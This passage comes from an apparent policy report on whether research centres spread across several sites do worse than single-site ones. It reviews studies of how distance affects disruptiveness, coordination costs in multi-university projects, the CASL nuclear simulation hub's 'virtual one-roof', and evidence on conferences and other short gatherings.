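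A small effect of distance on disruption might change sign under different statistical adjustments, as the effect of team size did in one reanalysis. Wu, Wang and Evans reported in 2019 that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. Petersen and colleagues reanalysed 7.8 million articles, adjusting for references and citations, and found that disruption rose slightly as teams grew from 3 to 25 authors. The difference between 2 and 25 authors was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they regard as noise. A preprint from October 2026 makes a stronger claim in its title, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. Petersen and colleagues did not repeat the distance analysis, so a change of sign there is only a possibility.

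Their adjustments are also debatable. A distant team may cite more because it combines more of other people's work, which is part of what makes it less disruptive. If so, removing the influence of the reference list also removes some of the effect that Lin and colleagues were trying to measure. The true effect may lie between the two estimates, both of which are small.

#### Papers that seem to cite nothing

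A separate dispute concerns faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, j and k are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found many such entries in the data behind a well-known claim that science has become less disruptive since 1945. They checked 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references. Such entries are more common among older papers, and when Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline in scores almost vanished.

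Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) defended their original claim in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They pointed out that a fifth of the entries they could match in their critics' dataset were not research but items such as obituaries, reviews and Dr. Seuss books. After removing every paper without references, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Nature published the criticism and a reply on the same day in August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics, Holst and colleagues, had softened their title and wrote that the artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

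The argument is about change over time, but it matters for distance because long-distance collaboration has also become more common. If old papers have inflated scores and old teams were mostly local, local teams will look more disruptive than they were. Lin and colleagues took their papers from Microsoft Academic Graph, also the source of the dataset that Holst and colleagues examined, and they list no filter for papers with no recorded references. Their adjustment for papers after 2000 would remove only part of the bias.

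In one check that did not use citations, Lin and colleagues counted papers that introduced a new scientific concept. The share was 0.40% for local teams and 0.32% for distant ones. For patents that introduced a new technology code, the shares were closer, at 3.33% and 3.22%. These figures support the main conclusion, but they are unadjusted, and the researchers' adjustments shrank the raw gap in disruption by more than four fifths.

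### Teams that split up

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of distance better. They followed unchanged groups of authors who published together first from one institution and then, after someone moved, from two or more. They also compared each paper only with others from the same field and year, which avoids most of the problems caused by gradual change over time. The faulty records should also matter little, because the average score in their sample is 0.003, and it could not be that low if many of the papers had a false score of 1.

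| | Lin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A local team shares | a city | an institution |
| A disruptive result means | a score above zero | an average score in the top tenth |
| Main comparison | the same author's local and distant papers | the same group before and after it splits |
| Adjusted gap | 0.9 points, from 20.4% | 0.6 points, from about 10% |
| Recent years | smaller gap after 2000 | no significant gap in the 2010s, an advantage after 2015 |

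The two estimates are similar relative to their starting points, at 4% and 6%. Chen and colleagues found a drop of 0.9 points in the year of the split, no clear difference one or two years later, and drops of 2 to 3 points in the third and fourth years. They describe the damage as persistent, but few groups keep publishing together that long, and the later estimates are imprecise.

For a new centre, the most important result is that the effect of distance changed over time. Splitting a team across locations made its research less disruptive in every period before 2010. In the 2010s the estimated effect was slightly positive but not statistically significant, and after 2015 it was positive and significant. The University of Oxford announced the working paper under the headline *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*. Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the working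 paper, also co-wrote a paper with almost the opposite message, published in Nature the following year.

The two results conflict less than the headlines do. Lin and colleagues estimated a penalty of 1.3 points for papers up to 2000 and 0.8 points for later ones, but did not look at the 2010s separately. The 0.8-point average could reflect a penalty that continued through the 2000s and then disappeared. For patents, the penalty seems to have grown slightly, though the change is small enough to be chance.

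Chen and colleagues credit better technology for the fading penalty, noting that Zoom, Slack and Google Drive all appeared after 2010. They also found that working apart did less harm to teams in countries with more broadband subscriptions. Their estimates imply a penalty of about 0.7 points at the sample's average level of broadband and almost none at the highest level. But this result is only marginally significant, and it is not fully independent evidence because broadband spread during the same years that the penalty faded.

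Another of their results points to a different explanation. After 2010, splitting up was more favourable for teams whose average university ranking rose as a result. Chen and colleagues think that a member who joins a stronger university picks up ideas from new colleagues and can now pass them on to the old team, which would be an advantage of having several sites. It's also possible that strong universities recruit people whose work is already going well, although the researchers found no sign that teams about to produce disruptive work were more likely to split.

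There are two reasons not to rely too much on the reversal. The data end in 2020, so papers from after 2015 had only a few years to collect citations, and their scores are noisy. The teams had also already worked together at one institution, so the study, like the case of the separated laboratories at Jussieu, shows what happens when established partners move apart. People who join a distributed centre without ever having shared a workplace have a harder task, and they have to cope with the extra institutions as well as the distance.

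### More citations, fewer disruptions

Distant teams do better on citations, a more familiar measure of success than disruption. Lin and colleagues found that the average number of citations a paper receives within five years increases with the distance between its authors. Using the same papers, a funder who judged centres by citations would therefore draw the opposite conclusion from one who judged them by disruption.

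Benjamin Jones, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi reported in *Multi-University Research Teams* (2008) that collaborations between universities were the fastest-growing kind of authorship in a set of 4.2 million papers. These collaborations produced the highest-impact papers when they included a top-tier university, which suggests that much of the benefit is a selection effect and comes from who takes part.

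The working paper on teams that split supports this reading. Chen and colleagues found that papers by the same authors received 6% fewer citations after a split. Distant teams may therefore be cited more than local ones because stronger teams form across distances, while distance itself may slightly reduce citations to a given team's papers. Comparing the same authors is more informative than comparing teams of different people, but it is imperfect because a group's later papers may be left over from an old project.

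Kyungjoon Lee and colleagues looked at much shorter distances in *Does Collocation Inform the Impact of Collaboration?* (2010). They located the offices of Harvard biomedical researchers who had published together between 1993 and 2003, and measured how far apart each paper's authors worked. In biomedicine, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually heads the laboratory. Papers received more citations when these two worked close together, even within a single building.

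Distance between any other authors showed no such pattern. When the first and last authors share a floor, the paper is often their laboratory's main project, but when they don't, it may be a side project for one of them. The finding could therefore reflect how much attention each paper got rather than how often its authors met. If closeness does matter, it seems to matter between a project's leader and the person doing most of the work, not across the whole team. A distributed centre could easily keep those two people at the same site for each project.

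## What does each extra institution cost a project?

A centre that keeps each project's leader and main researcher at one site still has to fit its projects together. If the sites belong to different universities, the people doing this must deal with several sets of rules, contracts and career incentives as well as the distance. Coordination cost is the time, money and lost results that come from aligning people across places or institutions. Little of it appears in a budget, which would not show, for example, a week spent waiting for a signature or an experiment that never happened because two groups each thought the other was running it.

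### Two studies of funded projects

*Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2003) presented results from 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Projects whose principal investigators came from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes. Cummings and Kiesler published a fuller account in 2005.

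The second, much larger study, Cummings and Kiesler's (2007) *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, examined 491 projects and their outcomes, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects did better when they carried out more coordination activities, especially dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators. But projects with more universities carried out fewer of these activities and had fewer outcomes.

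The projects with the most to coordinate did the least coordinating, probably because each coordination activity takes them more effort. Five investigators in one building can settle who will do what in a ten-minute conversation. If they work at five universities, they first have to find an hour when all five are free, so they put it off.

Cummings and Kiesler tested whether this shortage of coordination accounted for the weaker results, using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two things works through a third. Suppose each extra university goes with 0.4 fewer outcomes per project, but only 0.1 fewer among projects that coordinate equally well. Coordination would then account for 0.3 of the 0.4, or three quarters. From their actual data, they concluded that insufficient coordination explained the negative relationship.

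If that is right, a project with five universities could do as well as a project with one, provided it did the extra coordination. But the analysis can't establish this, because nobody assigned coordination to projects at random. An energetic investigator may both organise more and discover more. The result for knowledge transfer is particularly hard to interpret, since a team with few findings has little knowledge to transfer. Poor findings may therefore cause poor coordination as well as result from it.

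The projects may also have differed in difficulty. In a 2021 study of dispersed research teams, Mors notes that scientists tend to work with people nearby and look further away if they need to. If multi-university projects are more often those that no single university could manage, some of their shortfall reflects the difficulty of the problem. Outcomes such as new tools and trained students have no common unit, so a funder can't turn the finding into a price per university. These outcomes also aren't breakthroughs of the kind that the disruption index is meant to identify.

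### Disciplines, universities and kilometres

People often blame the difficulties of large centres on the mixture of disciplines. Cummings and Kiesler could examine this separately from the number of universities because one can vary without the other. A chemist and a statistician may work together at one university, and two chemists may work together from different universities.

Among the 62 projects, those with more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as those with fewer, but projects with more universities had worse results. This suggests that an interdisciplinary project within one university avoids much of the trouble. With only 62 projects, though, the study could have missed a moderate harm from mixing disciplines.

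The effect of distance is harder to separate from the effect of adding an institution. In 2003, Cummings and Kiesler called the problem "geographic dispersion" but measured it by the number of universities, and in 2005 they referred to universities instead. This measure treats two universities on the same street the same as two far apart, so the added difficulty could come from distance, from involving a second institution, or from both.

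One of their results suggests that distance causes at least part of the harm. Coordination methods that physically brought researchers together somewhat reduced it, even though visits don't change contracts or promotion rules. The Harvard grant experiment gives some evidence that institutions matter too, since a shared employer seemed to matter more than a shared campus. Neither result is strong enough to show how much of the harm comes from distance and how much from institutions.

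### Where the cost comes from

Cummings (2010), in *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, listed differences between universities that might make joint work harder. He labelled the list work in progress and left open how these differences affect coordination costs, so it doesn't show which of them matter most.

The most visible cost of an extra institution is a less flexible budget. A funder usually pays one lead university, which passes shares to its partners through subcontracts, as the nuclear simulation Hub did. Each subcontract fixes a budget and a task. The first year's results might show that the modelling group needs twice as much money and the chemists half as much. A director with one payroll can then reassign people, but the head of a consortium has to renegotiate with two universities, at least one of which will lose income. Universities also charge different overhead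 rates, so moving a task between them changes what it costs.

Rules can block work that everyone involved wants to do. In a 2011 essay, *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science*, Cummings and Kiesler describe a researcher whose project needed to move equipment from one partner university to another, but accounting rules and legal barriers prevented it. Partners may also have different teaching calendars, so that one group is free when the other is marking exams. One university may have an office that must assess any intellectual property, while its partner does not. In medical or social research, two ethics boards may ask for different consent forms for the same study.

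Career incentives cause less visible problems. Departments differ in which journals they value, whether they reward interdisciplinary work and how much credit they give to authors not listed first. An assistant professor whose department counts only first-author papers has good reason to neglect the joint paper in favour of her own, even if she supports the project. The director of a consortium can't easily fix this, because another university decides whether the professor is promoted.

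Some of these costs arise once for each institution, and others arise for each pair of institutions that must work together. A lead university with *n* − 1 partners needs *n* − 1 subcontracts. If every institution also has to exchange samples or data with every other, the number of links is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

The cost of an extra institution depends heavily on its role in the project. Going from two institutions to five raises the number of subcontracts from one to four and the number of links between institutions from one to ten. A sixth institution adds one link if it only sends its results to the lead, but five if it must work with all the others.

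### Why the published papers look better

Studies of papers seem to contradict the NSF studies. Jones and colleagues compared papers written across two US universities with papers written within one, from 1995 to 2005, adjusting for subfield, team size and year. In science and engineering, 32.7% of single-university papers received above-average citations, and the share was 2.9 percentage points higher for two-university papers. The advantage was 6.2 points for pairs of top-ranked universities, but papers from pairs of the lowest-ranked universities did slightly worse than papers from just one of them. Jones and colleagues suggest that their results may challenge the view that working within one university brings decisive advantages.

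Both kinds of study can be right, because a database of papers contains only collaborations that produced a paper. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 single-university projects publish 300 papers and 100 two-university projects publish 250. At the rates Jones and colleagues found, about 98 of the single-university papers and 89 of the two-university papers would have above-average citations. The average two-university paper would be better cited, but the funder would get fewer well-cited papers from the same number of projects. If the loss of output were small enough, the two-university projects would produce more well-cited papers.

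Jones and colleagues also looked only at pairs of universities in this comparison, so their result is little evidence of what happens when a project adds a fifth or sixth. A funder who requires consortia to include many institutions, whatever each contributes, may make projects harder to coordinate without getting the benefit that leading universities get from choosing each other.

### Four conditions for working at a distance

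The number of universities involved can't explain why some distributed projects run smoothly and others don't. In *Distance Matters*, Olson and Olson proposed four conditions that make remote work more likely to succeed: common ground, loosely coupled work, readiness to collaborate and readiness to use the technology. They drew on more than ten years of field and laboratory studies, mostly of teams in companies, and presented their ideas as hypotheses to be tested.

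People with more common ground need to explain less to each other. Olson and Olson watched a formal video meeting between American and Mexican employees of one company. When the camera moved and showed an American at the Mexican site, the Americans relaxed and began to joke with him. In their laboratory studies, people who shared a language and culture managed well with sound alone, while people who didn't share them did worse without video. They advise teams with little common ground to travel and get to know each other, or at least to use video.

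Olson and Olson argue that how tightly work is coupled depends partly on how ambiguous the task is. Tightly coupled work needs complex exchanges with quick replies, while in loosely coupled work people often already know what to do. Writing a paper together falls in between, since co-authors plan it closely and then draft sections separately. Olson and Olson found that companies often gave up on doing tightly coupled work remotely and reassigned it to people at one site, and they recommend planning for this from the start.

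Their most striking figures come from six software teams at one company, each sharing a single project room. These teams produced twice as much per unit of staff time as the company average and cut development time by two thirds. But they had also learned a new development method, had no other projects, and shared the room at a stage that suited intense effort, so the result can't show how much the room contributed. It also compares shared rooms with ordinary offices, so it isn't direct evidence about one site against several.

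People are ready to collaborate when they have a reason to share. Space physicists had long worked together before they did so over the internet, and they took to remote collaboration easily. In a biomedical project, many leading researchers remained uninterested because they feared losing control of their data and seeing someone else get credit for a discovery. Researchers in the project who needed an analysis that only one laboratory could perform were eager to take part.

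Technology readiness is the extent to which a team has already made collaboration tools part of its work. Buying the tools doesn't make a team ready. Employees at a computer company never learned to use a shared online workspace because they were busy and had no training, and one felt they had missed the meeting where somebody explained it.

### A dataset and a new method

Two hypothetical projects show how the conditions work together. In the first, five universities each measure the electrical conductivity of 400 materials, following the same written procedure, and combine the results into one dataset. In the second, a chemist, an instrument builder and a modeller at three universities try to film the surface of a catalyst during a reaction, which nobody has done before.

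| Condition | Shared dataset | New experimental method |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | The written procedure and a set of reference samples provide most of it | Low at first: a surface that the chemist calls clean may be too dirty for the instrument |
| Coupling | Loose, except when agreeing the procedure and merging the data | Tight, because each failure determines what to try next |
| Readiness to collaborate | Doubtful, if groups want to publish their own measurements first | Probably high, since none of the three can succeed alone |
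| Technology readiness | Everyone must use the same database properly | Video helps to discuss results, but not to adjust an instrument |

Suppose the new method takes 60 rounds of making a sample, measuring it and deciding what to change. If a round takes two days in one building and seven days between universities, splitting the work between universities adds 300 days, raising the total from 120 to 420. The dataset project has more universities, but it might have the same five-day delay only twice, once when it distributes the reference samples and once when it merges the results, which adds 10 days.

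The main risk to the dataset is that a group will lack the motivation to share its measurements. A rule that gives every contributor authorship might help, but a shared building would do little. The three researchers working on the method already want to work together, but distance slows them down. They should need a shared site less over time, because once the method works reliably and they have written it down, other laboratories can use it with much less contact.

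### How physicists organise large collaborations

The Olsons later developed these ideas into a theory of remote scientific collaboration, known as TORSC. It adds management, including how a project plans and makes decisions, to the original conditions. According to a summary of the theory in a newsletter of the LTER Network, which connects long-term ecological research sites, diverse viewpoints on a common problem can produce revolutionary science. But large and diverse groups also tend to have less common ground and trust, so they need stricter coordination.

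*Structures of Scientific Collaboration* (Shrum, Genuth and Chompalov, 2007) compared 53 collaborations in physics and related sciences, each involving several organisations. Scientists said they disliked bureaucracy, but most of the collaborations used it constructively. Trust between participants was not necessarily associated with success, and formal structures reduced the need for it.

For a large detector, for example, a written agreement can specify which group will build each component, its exact dimensions and the delivery date. A group in another country can then do its part in its own way, without knowing the others well. The agreement makes the work more loosely coupled. It also thoroughly divides responsibility for tasks, one of the activities that Cummings and Kiesler found lacking in projects with many universities.

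Shrum, Genuth and Chompalov found that particle physics experiments relied more on broad participation and consensus than projects in other fields did, so their results don't show that every successful collaboration needs a strict hierarchy. Their 53 cases come from collaborations that historians of physics had documented, and probably under-represent attempts that collapsed early. The cases show that formal organisation can hold a large distributed project together, but not how often it does so.

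The method suits some kinds of research better than others. Physicists can often specify the parts of an instrument years before they use it. Cummings and Kiesler warn that in other fields, discoveries may require a team to change its goals, members or tasks midway, which a detailed division of labour makes harder. They also note that most scientists have no training in management and learn it by trial and error. A small NSF project can't usually afford the engineers and professional managers who look after the agreements in a large physics collaboration.

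Biologists learned to organise in a similar way during the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003 and involved thousands of scientists at centres in several countries. John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre in Britain, recalled that "at first everyone did everything", until the centre recruited specialists and divided the work between them. Sequencing DNA was easy to divide because different centres could work on different stretches of the genome and combine the results. This made it more like the invented dataset than the invented method.

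### Later revisions

*Does Distance Still Matter?* (2014) compares four close observational studies of international software development. It supports the importance of common ground, readiness to collaborate and management, but argues that the claims about two of the four conditions, coupling and technology, need refining. Closely coupled tasks, in which people depend on each other every day, encouraged remote colleagues to make the extra effort that collaboration required. People with separate tasks can lose touch without noticing.

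This weakens the advice to give distant partners only loosely coupled work, at least for software. Programmers can all work on the same code from anywhere, but the chemist and the instrument builder can't do that with a fragile sample, and extra effort wouldn't remove the five-day delay in each round.

Technology is probably a smaller obstacle than it was in 2000. *New Fundamentals for CSCW Research*, an essay written fifteen years after the Olsons' paper, describes collaboration across distance as the new normal in engineering, research and software development. This fits the finding that splitting up a team no longer made its papers less disruptive in the 2010s. But video calls don't change overhead rates or promotion rules, so the problems caused by extra employers may have shrunk less than those caused by distance. Both NSF studies predate these changes.

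Cummings and Kiesler later revised their reassuring result about disciplines. In *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013), they and two colleagues tracked the publications and citations of 549 research groups rather than relying on investigators' reports about their own projects. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member contributed less when the group spanned more institutions, or more disciplines. Mixing fields may therefore harm productivity more in a large project than in a small one. The researchers suggest that diversity may work better in smaller, more cohesive units, which a centre of 100 people could form whether it had one site or five.

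## Can video links and regular visits replace a shared building?

The Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors (CASL), the Department of Energy's nuclear simulation Hub, had to coordinate researchers at ten institutions. In 2010 it began work on a "virtual reactor", software that would predict how a commercial nuclear reactor behaves. Its leaders tried to get the benefits of a shared building without asking everyone to move. They used video links, a detailed common plan and regular gatherings, which together made up the "virtual one-roof".

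### How CASL worked

CASL described its organisation in *Technology Transition Case Study*, which it prepared for a 2015 review of the Department of Energy's technology programmes. Its ten founding partners chose one another in late 2009. Four were national laboratories (Oak Ridge, Idaho, Los Alamos and Sandia) and three were universities (MIT, Michigan and North Carolina State). The other three came from the nuclear industry: the reactor builder Westinghouse, the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs nuclear plants, and the Electric Power Research Institute. The department agreed to pay $24 million a year for five years.

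The software had to integrate several fields closely. One problem CASL worked on was crud, a deposit that builds up on fuel rods and can shift power from one part of the reactor core to another. To predict this, a program has to model water flow, water chemistry and neutron behaviour together, because each affects the others. CASL had four groups for the different kinds of physics, a fifth to combine their software and a sixth to apply and test the result. It also appointed "integrators", several of them from the industrial partners, who usually met the programmers at least once a month and judged how well the software dealt with a particular problem. Integration was therefore part of certain people's jobs and did not depend on chance meetings between specialists.

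CASL's senior leaders worked mainly from Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the director had the final say over how to divide the money. According to CASL's *One-Roof Culture*, each partner was to set up a "satellite" with offices and meeting space where its own people from different fields could sit together. CASL never tested whether video and visits could replace a shared building for everyone, because the people with the most to coordinate already had one.

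CASL gave its sites a new plan of work every six months. It set more than 100 milestones a year, each with an owner and completion criteria, and changing one required a formal procedure. Cummings and Kiesler had found that projects with many universities tend to neglect dividing responsibility in this way.

CASL also held a formal "collocation week" every month, with detailed reviews, planning sessions and working meetings on upcoming milestones in place of the usual weekly updates. People met in person, often at Oak Ridge, in alternate months and by video in the others. CASL defined co-location as a significant number of its people gathering in a single physical setting, so only the in-person weeks met its own definition. There were about six of these a year, or 12% of working time.

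CASL built a collaboration laboratory at Oak Ridge for the virtual weeks and everyday contact. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Virtual Office Community and Computing Lab* (2013) describes small conference rooms with a camera hidden behind the screen at eye level, so that people thousands of miles apart could look each other in the eye. Nine of the ten core partners had this equipment. The laboratory also had large displays for three-dimensional models and a wall of whiteboards called the "Battlefield of Ideas". April Lewis, who developed the laboratory, said it "substantially reduces collaboration costs", but gave no figures.

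Brucks and Levav blamed the loss of creative ideas over video on partners looking too much at each other. If they are right, CASL's large shared displays may have helped its scientists more than the hidden cameras meant to improve eye contact. Other organisations did at least want the equipment or the expertise. By 2017 the laboratory's staff had been asked to support the Critical Materials Hub and the Army Research Laboratory, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Virtual Office Community and Computing Laboratory* (2017).

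### CASL's judgement of itself

After almost five years, CASL concluded that physical co-location was "essential for success, but not always required for the task at hand". It advised future Hubs to use secure video aggressively, because travel was expensive and slow.

This is a self-assessment by people who had good reason to present their centre well. They could compare physical weeks with virtual ones from experience, but they had no single-site CASL to compare themselves with. The case study reports 541 completed milestones, which CASL had set itself, and more than 1,300 publications, technical reports and invited presentations, a total that mixes peer-reviewed papers with talks. The department also renewed the Hub for a second five years.

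The "test stands" are better evidence of integration. In these trials, an outside organisation or an industrial partner used the software on a problem of its own, with limited help from CASL, and reported what went wrong. Westinghouse used it to predict how its new AP1000 reactor would behave at start-up, and the Tennessee Valley Authority used it to study an unexplained flow of water at the bottom of a reactor. The sites almost certainly had to make their parts work together for the software to be usable. However, the first three hosts were all founding partners, who had helped guide the software and wanted it to succeed.

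CASL was also well suited to working at a distance, because its main product was software and its goal was clear enough to break into milestones. A centre whose chemists are still looking for a material that works could not plan so far ahead, and would have to send samples between sites rather than just files.

Some of CASL's difficulties had little to do with distance. When Congress funded the government in monthly instalments, contract staff had to amend the partners' subcontracts every month. The partners disagreed widely about how much project management was necessary. The four institutions that owned most of the software were still working on a licensing agreement at the end of the first five years.

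### What gatherings cost

In *The Department of Energy's Energy Innovation Hubs* (2013), the department's Office of Inspector General reported on the first three Hubs. The auditors found no serious problems with how the Hubs operated, but they considered the spending on "working" meals and refreshments at gatherings unreasonable at a time of budget cuts.

| Hub | What the auditors counted | Cost |
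|---|---|---|
| Energy-efficient buildings | 52 working lunches and 48 other occasions with refreshments, over 18 months | $50,157 |
| Nuclear simulation (CASL) | Meals at 38 events, over 23 months | $53,315 |
| Fuels from sunlight | Two annual conferences for all staff | $123,808 |

CASL's meals came to about 0.1% of its budget for the period. Travel probably cost much more. If 60 people each made six trips a year to Oak Ridge at $2,000 a trip, both invented figures, CASL would spend $720,000 a year, or 3% of its budget. Each traveller would also spend six weeks a year away from home, which may matter more than the money to someone with young children.

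The fuels-from-sunlight Hub was split between Pasadena, in southern California, and Berkeley, in northern California. The department's Office of Science, which oversaw the Hub, objected that a draft of the audit seemed to imply that the Hub should not have held its annual conferences. The office agreed that video was an essential and cheap way to meet, but argued that researchers still needed to gather in large groups because collaboration depended on spontaneous exchanges and the transfer of tacit knowledge. The auditors changed the report and explained that they had meant only to point out possible savings. They also noted that the Office of Nuclear Energy, which oversaw CASL, had reported savings from replacing some face-to-face meetings with video.

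The Office of Science offered an argument but no data. Its point about spontaneous exchanges is plausible for a large conference, where people talk over lunch, so saving money on lunches seems counterproductive. Its point about tacit knowledge is less convincing, because listening to a talk can't replace working beside someone. CASL's physical weeks, when people worked on a shared task, were closer to a laboratory visit.

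### What happens when a conference is cancelled

The evidence is better on whether short meetings lead to collaboration. In August 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice. The organisers had already published the programme, so *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) could identify thousands of people who would have met there and trace whether they later wrote papers together.

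They compared the 2012 meeting with those of 2009 to 2011, and used a similar conference, the Midwest Political Science Association's annual meeting, to account for changes over time. If political scientists in general had become less likely to collaborate after 2012, people from both conferences should have shown the decline. The researchers also compared each person with their own record at other meetings. The data covered 17,467 academics.

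Normally, about 16% of the people on a programme went on to write a new paper with someone else on it during the period the researchers examined. The cancellation lowered that share by 2.4 percentage points, or about a sixth. The main estimates were:

| Later wrote a paper with | Average share | Change after the cancellation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the programme | 15.6% | −2.4 |
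| Someone from the same institution | 5.8% | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Someone from another institution | 12.1% | −2.2 |
| Someone presenting on the same theme | 4.9% | −2.5 |
| An existing co-author | 3.4% | −0.5 (not significant) |
| A new co-author | 14.1% | −1.9 |

Campos and colleagues conclude that conferences mainly help people from different institutions who already work on related topics. The finding about related topics fits the Harvard grant experiment, where sharing a room helped only people from the same clinical area. But the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only people who were certain to attend. The difference between collaboration within and between institutions is also less clear than the conclusion suggests. Collaboration fell by about 15% of its average within institutions and 18% between them, and the estimate is too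 imprecise to show that the two differ. Among people certain to attend, however, collaboration within institutions did not fall.

The cancellation had no detectable effect on how many papers people published. They wrote slightly fewer with others on the programme and slightly more with people who were not, though neither change was statistically significant. The cancellation may therefore have changed who worked together without reducing the total, much as the laboratories that moved at Jussieu replaced some partners with others. It may still have led to worse matches, because papers by pairs from the cancelled meeting appeared in journals ranked five places lower on average than those by pairs whose conference had gone ahead.

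Campos and colleagues estimate that the storm stopped only 76 pairs from writing together. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* puts the expected total at 624, so about one in eight was lost. The programme contained 8.8 million possible pairs. At the same rate per pair, a centre of 100 people that met once a year would gain one extra partnership in about 23 years. At the rate from the Harvard experiment, where people shared a subject and could apply for a grant together, a single meeting would lead to about six. The difference suggests that who attends a gathering, and what they can do together afterwards, matters more than the meeting itself, though neither figure is a forecast.

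#### Other short meetings

A conference can also spread ideas among people who never become co-authors. Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the same cancellation to study 29,142 articles and found that presenting a paper at a conference increases its academic impact. Researchers at other sites are probably more likely to use a result if they have heard its author explain it.

Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary colocation and collaborative discovery*, studied the Gordon Research Conferences, a prestigious series in the natural sciences. They followed more than 1,200 people who attended 15 of these conferences, according to *Make the Most of Your Time (and Money)* in ESSEC Knowledge, a publication of Chai's business school. They compared collaboration among attendees with collaboration among similar scientists who had not attended, and inferred that the conferences had a positive effect.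 The natural sciences are closer to an energy centre's work than political science is, but the comparison is less secure than one created by a hurricane, because scientists choose whether to apply. Two scientists with the same publication record may differ in how keen they are to find partners, and the keener one is more likely to apply.

Repeated meetings seem to have a larger effect than single ones. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* studied scientists who sat together on panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. It used differences in when people served to separate the effect of meeting from the effect of similar interests, which panel members often have. Scientists who had served together cited each other more, for up to 10 years after they first met, and the effect was larger for those who had met more often. One meeting should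 be enough to make people aware of each other's work, so the paper infers that familiarity matters too. This supports holding regular gatherings after a centre's launch. But a citation takes much less effort than a joint experiment, so the same meetings might have less effect on collaboration.

### Sharing data instead of a building

A shared laboratory gives researchers access to each other's results, among other things. The Energy Materials Network, a group of Department of Energy research consortia, tried to provide that access online. Its Data Hubs, begun in 2016, give each consortium a secure website where members can store and share data. By 2021, seven consortia used them, including HydroGEN, which works on splitting water to make hydrogen.

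The Department of Energy's *Sharing Data in Virtual Hubs Streamlines Energy Materials Research, Spurs Collaboration* (2021) calls the platforms "virtual laboratories" that save time and money. This claim is based on a paper by researchers at two of the department's own laboratories, and the department's summary doesn't compare the consortia with others that lacked a platform. A common infrastructure does mean that seven consortia don't each have to build their own.

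A data platform would suit the previous section's invented project, in which five universities measure the conductivity of 400 materials. Everyone could see which materials were finished, and a group whose reference sample gave an odd value would find out before measuring another 80 materials. A platform would help less with developing a new experimental method, where the most useful information may be something nobody has thought to record. It also can't make a reluctant group share, since the group can delay uploading its data just as it could delay emailing it.

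### Advice for virtual and hybrid teams

The National Academies report of 2025 gives advice on all of these methods, but it describes much of the evidence for recommended practices in team science as "anecdotal or correlational". The committee also found it unclear whether the collaborative features of modern software make science teams more effective. Some of the advice below comes from an earlier report, the National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015), whose recommendations the committee reviewed.

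| Advice | Support |
|---|---|
| Choose tools that suit the team's layout, skills and accessibility needs, and review them as the team changes | Weak: sensible, but mostly from case studies and correlations |
| Agree how to use the tools, and train everyone | Weak to moderate: field studies describe tools that failed because nobody had time to learn them |
| Let grants pay for travel, meetings and team-building | Moderate for travel and meetings: the hurricane and review-panel studies suggest that meeting has lasting effects, though neither studied a research centre |
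| Pay for technology that helps distant members take part | Weak: CASL valued it, but had no comparison group |
| Give each site some semi-independent tasks (2015) | Moderate: studies of companies support it, but some software teams coped well with closely linked tasks |
| Use team training to build a shared vocabulary and way of working (2015) | Weak: training has changed attitudes more clearly than results |

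The National Academies describe two studies that show the limits of training. Morgan and colleagues (2021) studied a workshop of two half-days for interdisciplinary university teams. Afterwards, participants rated themselves readier to collaborate and showed more trust, but were no clearer about their roles or goals. Hawk and colleagues (2024) compared participants in "innovation labs", workshops where early-career researchers develop ideas together, with scientists who took part in an institute's normal activities. The lab participants were more likely to intend to apply for grants, but their research productivity differed little or not at all. Funders should therefore be wary of judging a gathering by participants' enthusiasm at the end.

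With hybrid work, it may also matter who is present at the same time. The National Academies take the drop in ideas under hybrid work at the Indian technology firm as a sign that innovation suffers when engineers are not in the office together. If so, two researchers who each come in three days a week but overlap on only one may get little benefit from their shared building. CASL avoided this by having everyone gather in the same week. The Indian study also cautions that lost ideas have to be weighed against employees' productivity and satisfaction. A centre with rigid attendance rules might lose good people.

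### What gatherings can and can't replace

Regular gatherings are probably a good substitute for a shared building when people need to find partners and get to know each other. The cancelled conference shows that a four-day meeting can lead to papers years later, and the review panels suggest that familiarity lasts. At Jussieu, laboratories whose members already knew each other seemed able to keep working together after they moved apart. Gatherings also seem suitable for planning and for reviewing work in detail, as CASL did in its collocation weeks.

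Gatherings are a poorer substitute for noticing what colleagues are doing. The National Research Council points out that distant colleagues don't know what someone is working on or what is holding her up unless they visit or she makes the effort to tell them. CASL's milestones and weekly meetings made some of that reporting routine. But a missed milestone shows only that a task is late, while someone at the next bench might have seen that a faulty pump was delaying it.

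Visits are also too infrequent for work that depends on handling the same objects every day. The new experimental method in the previous section's example needed 60 rounds of work, at two days each in one building and seven between universities. Suppose the team met in a laboratory for one week every two months, as CASL's staff did. It would complete about three rounds during each visit and seven or eight before the next, so the work would take about 340 days, compared with 420 with no visits and 120 in one building. If the researchers instead spent the first two months together and then returned to their own universities, they would finish in 270 days.

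## Did the energy centres with one site do better?

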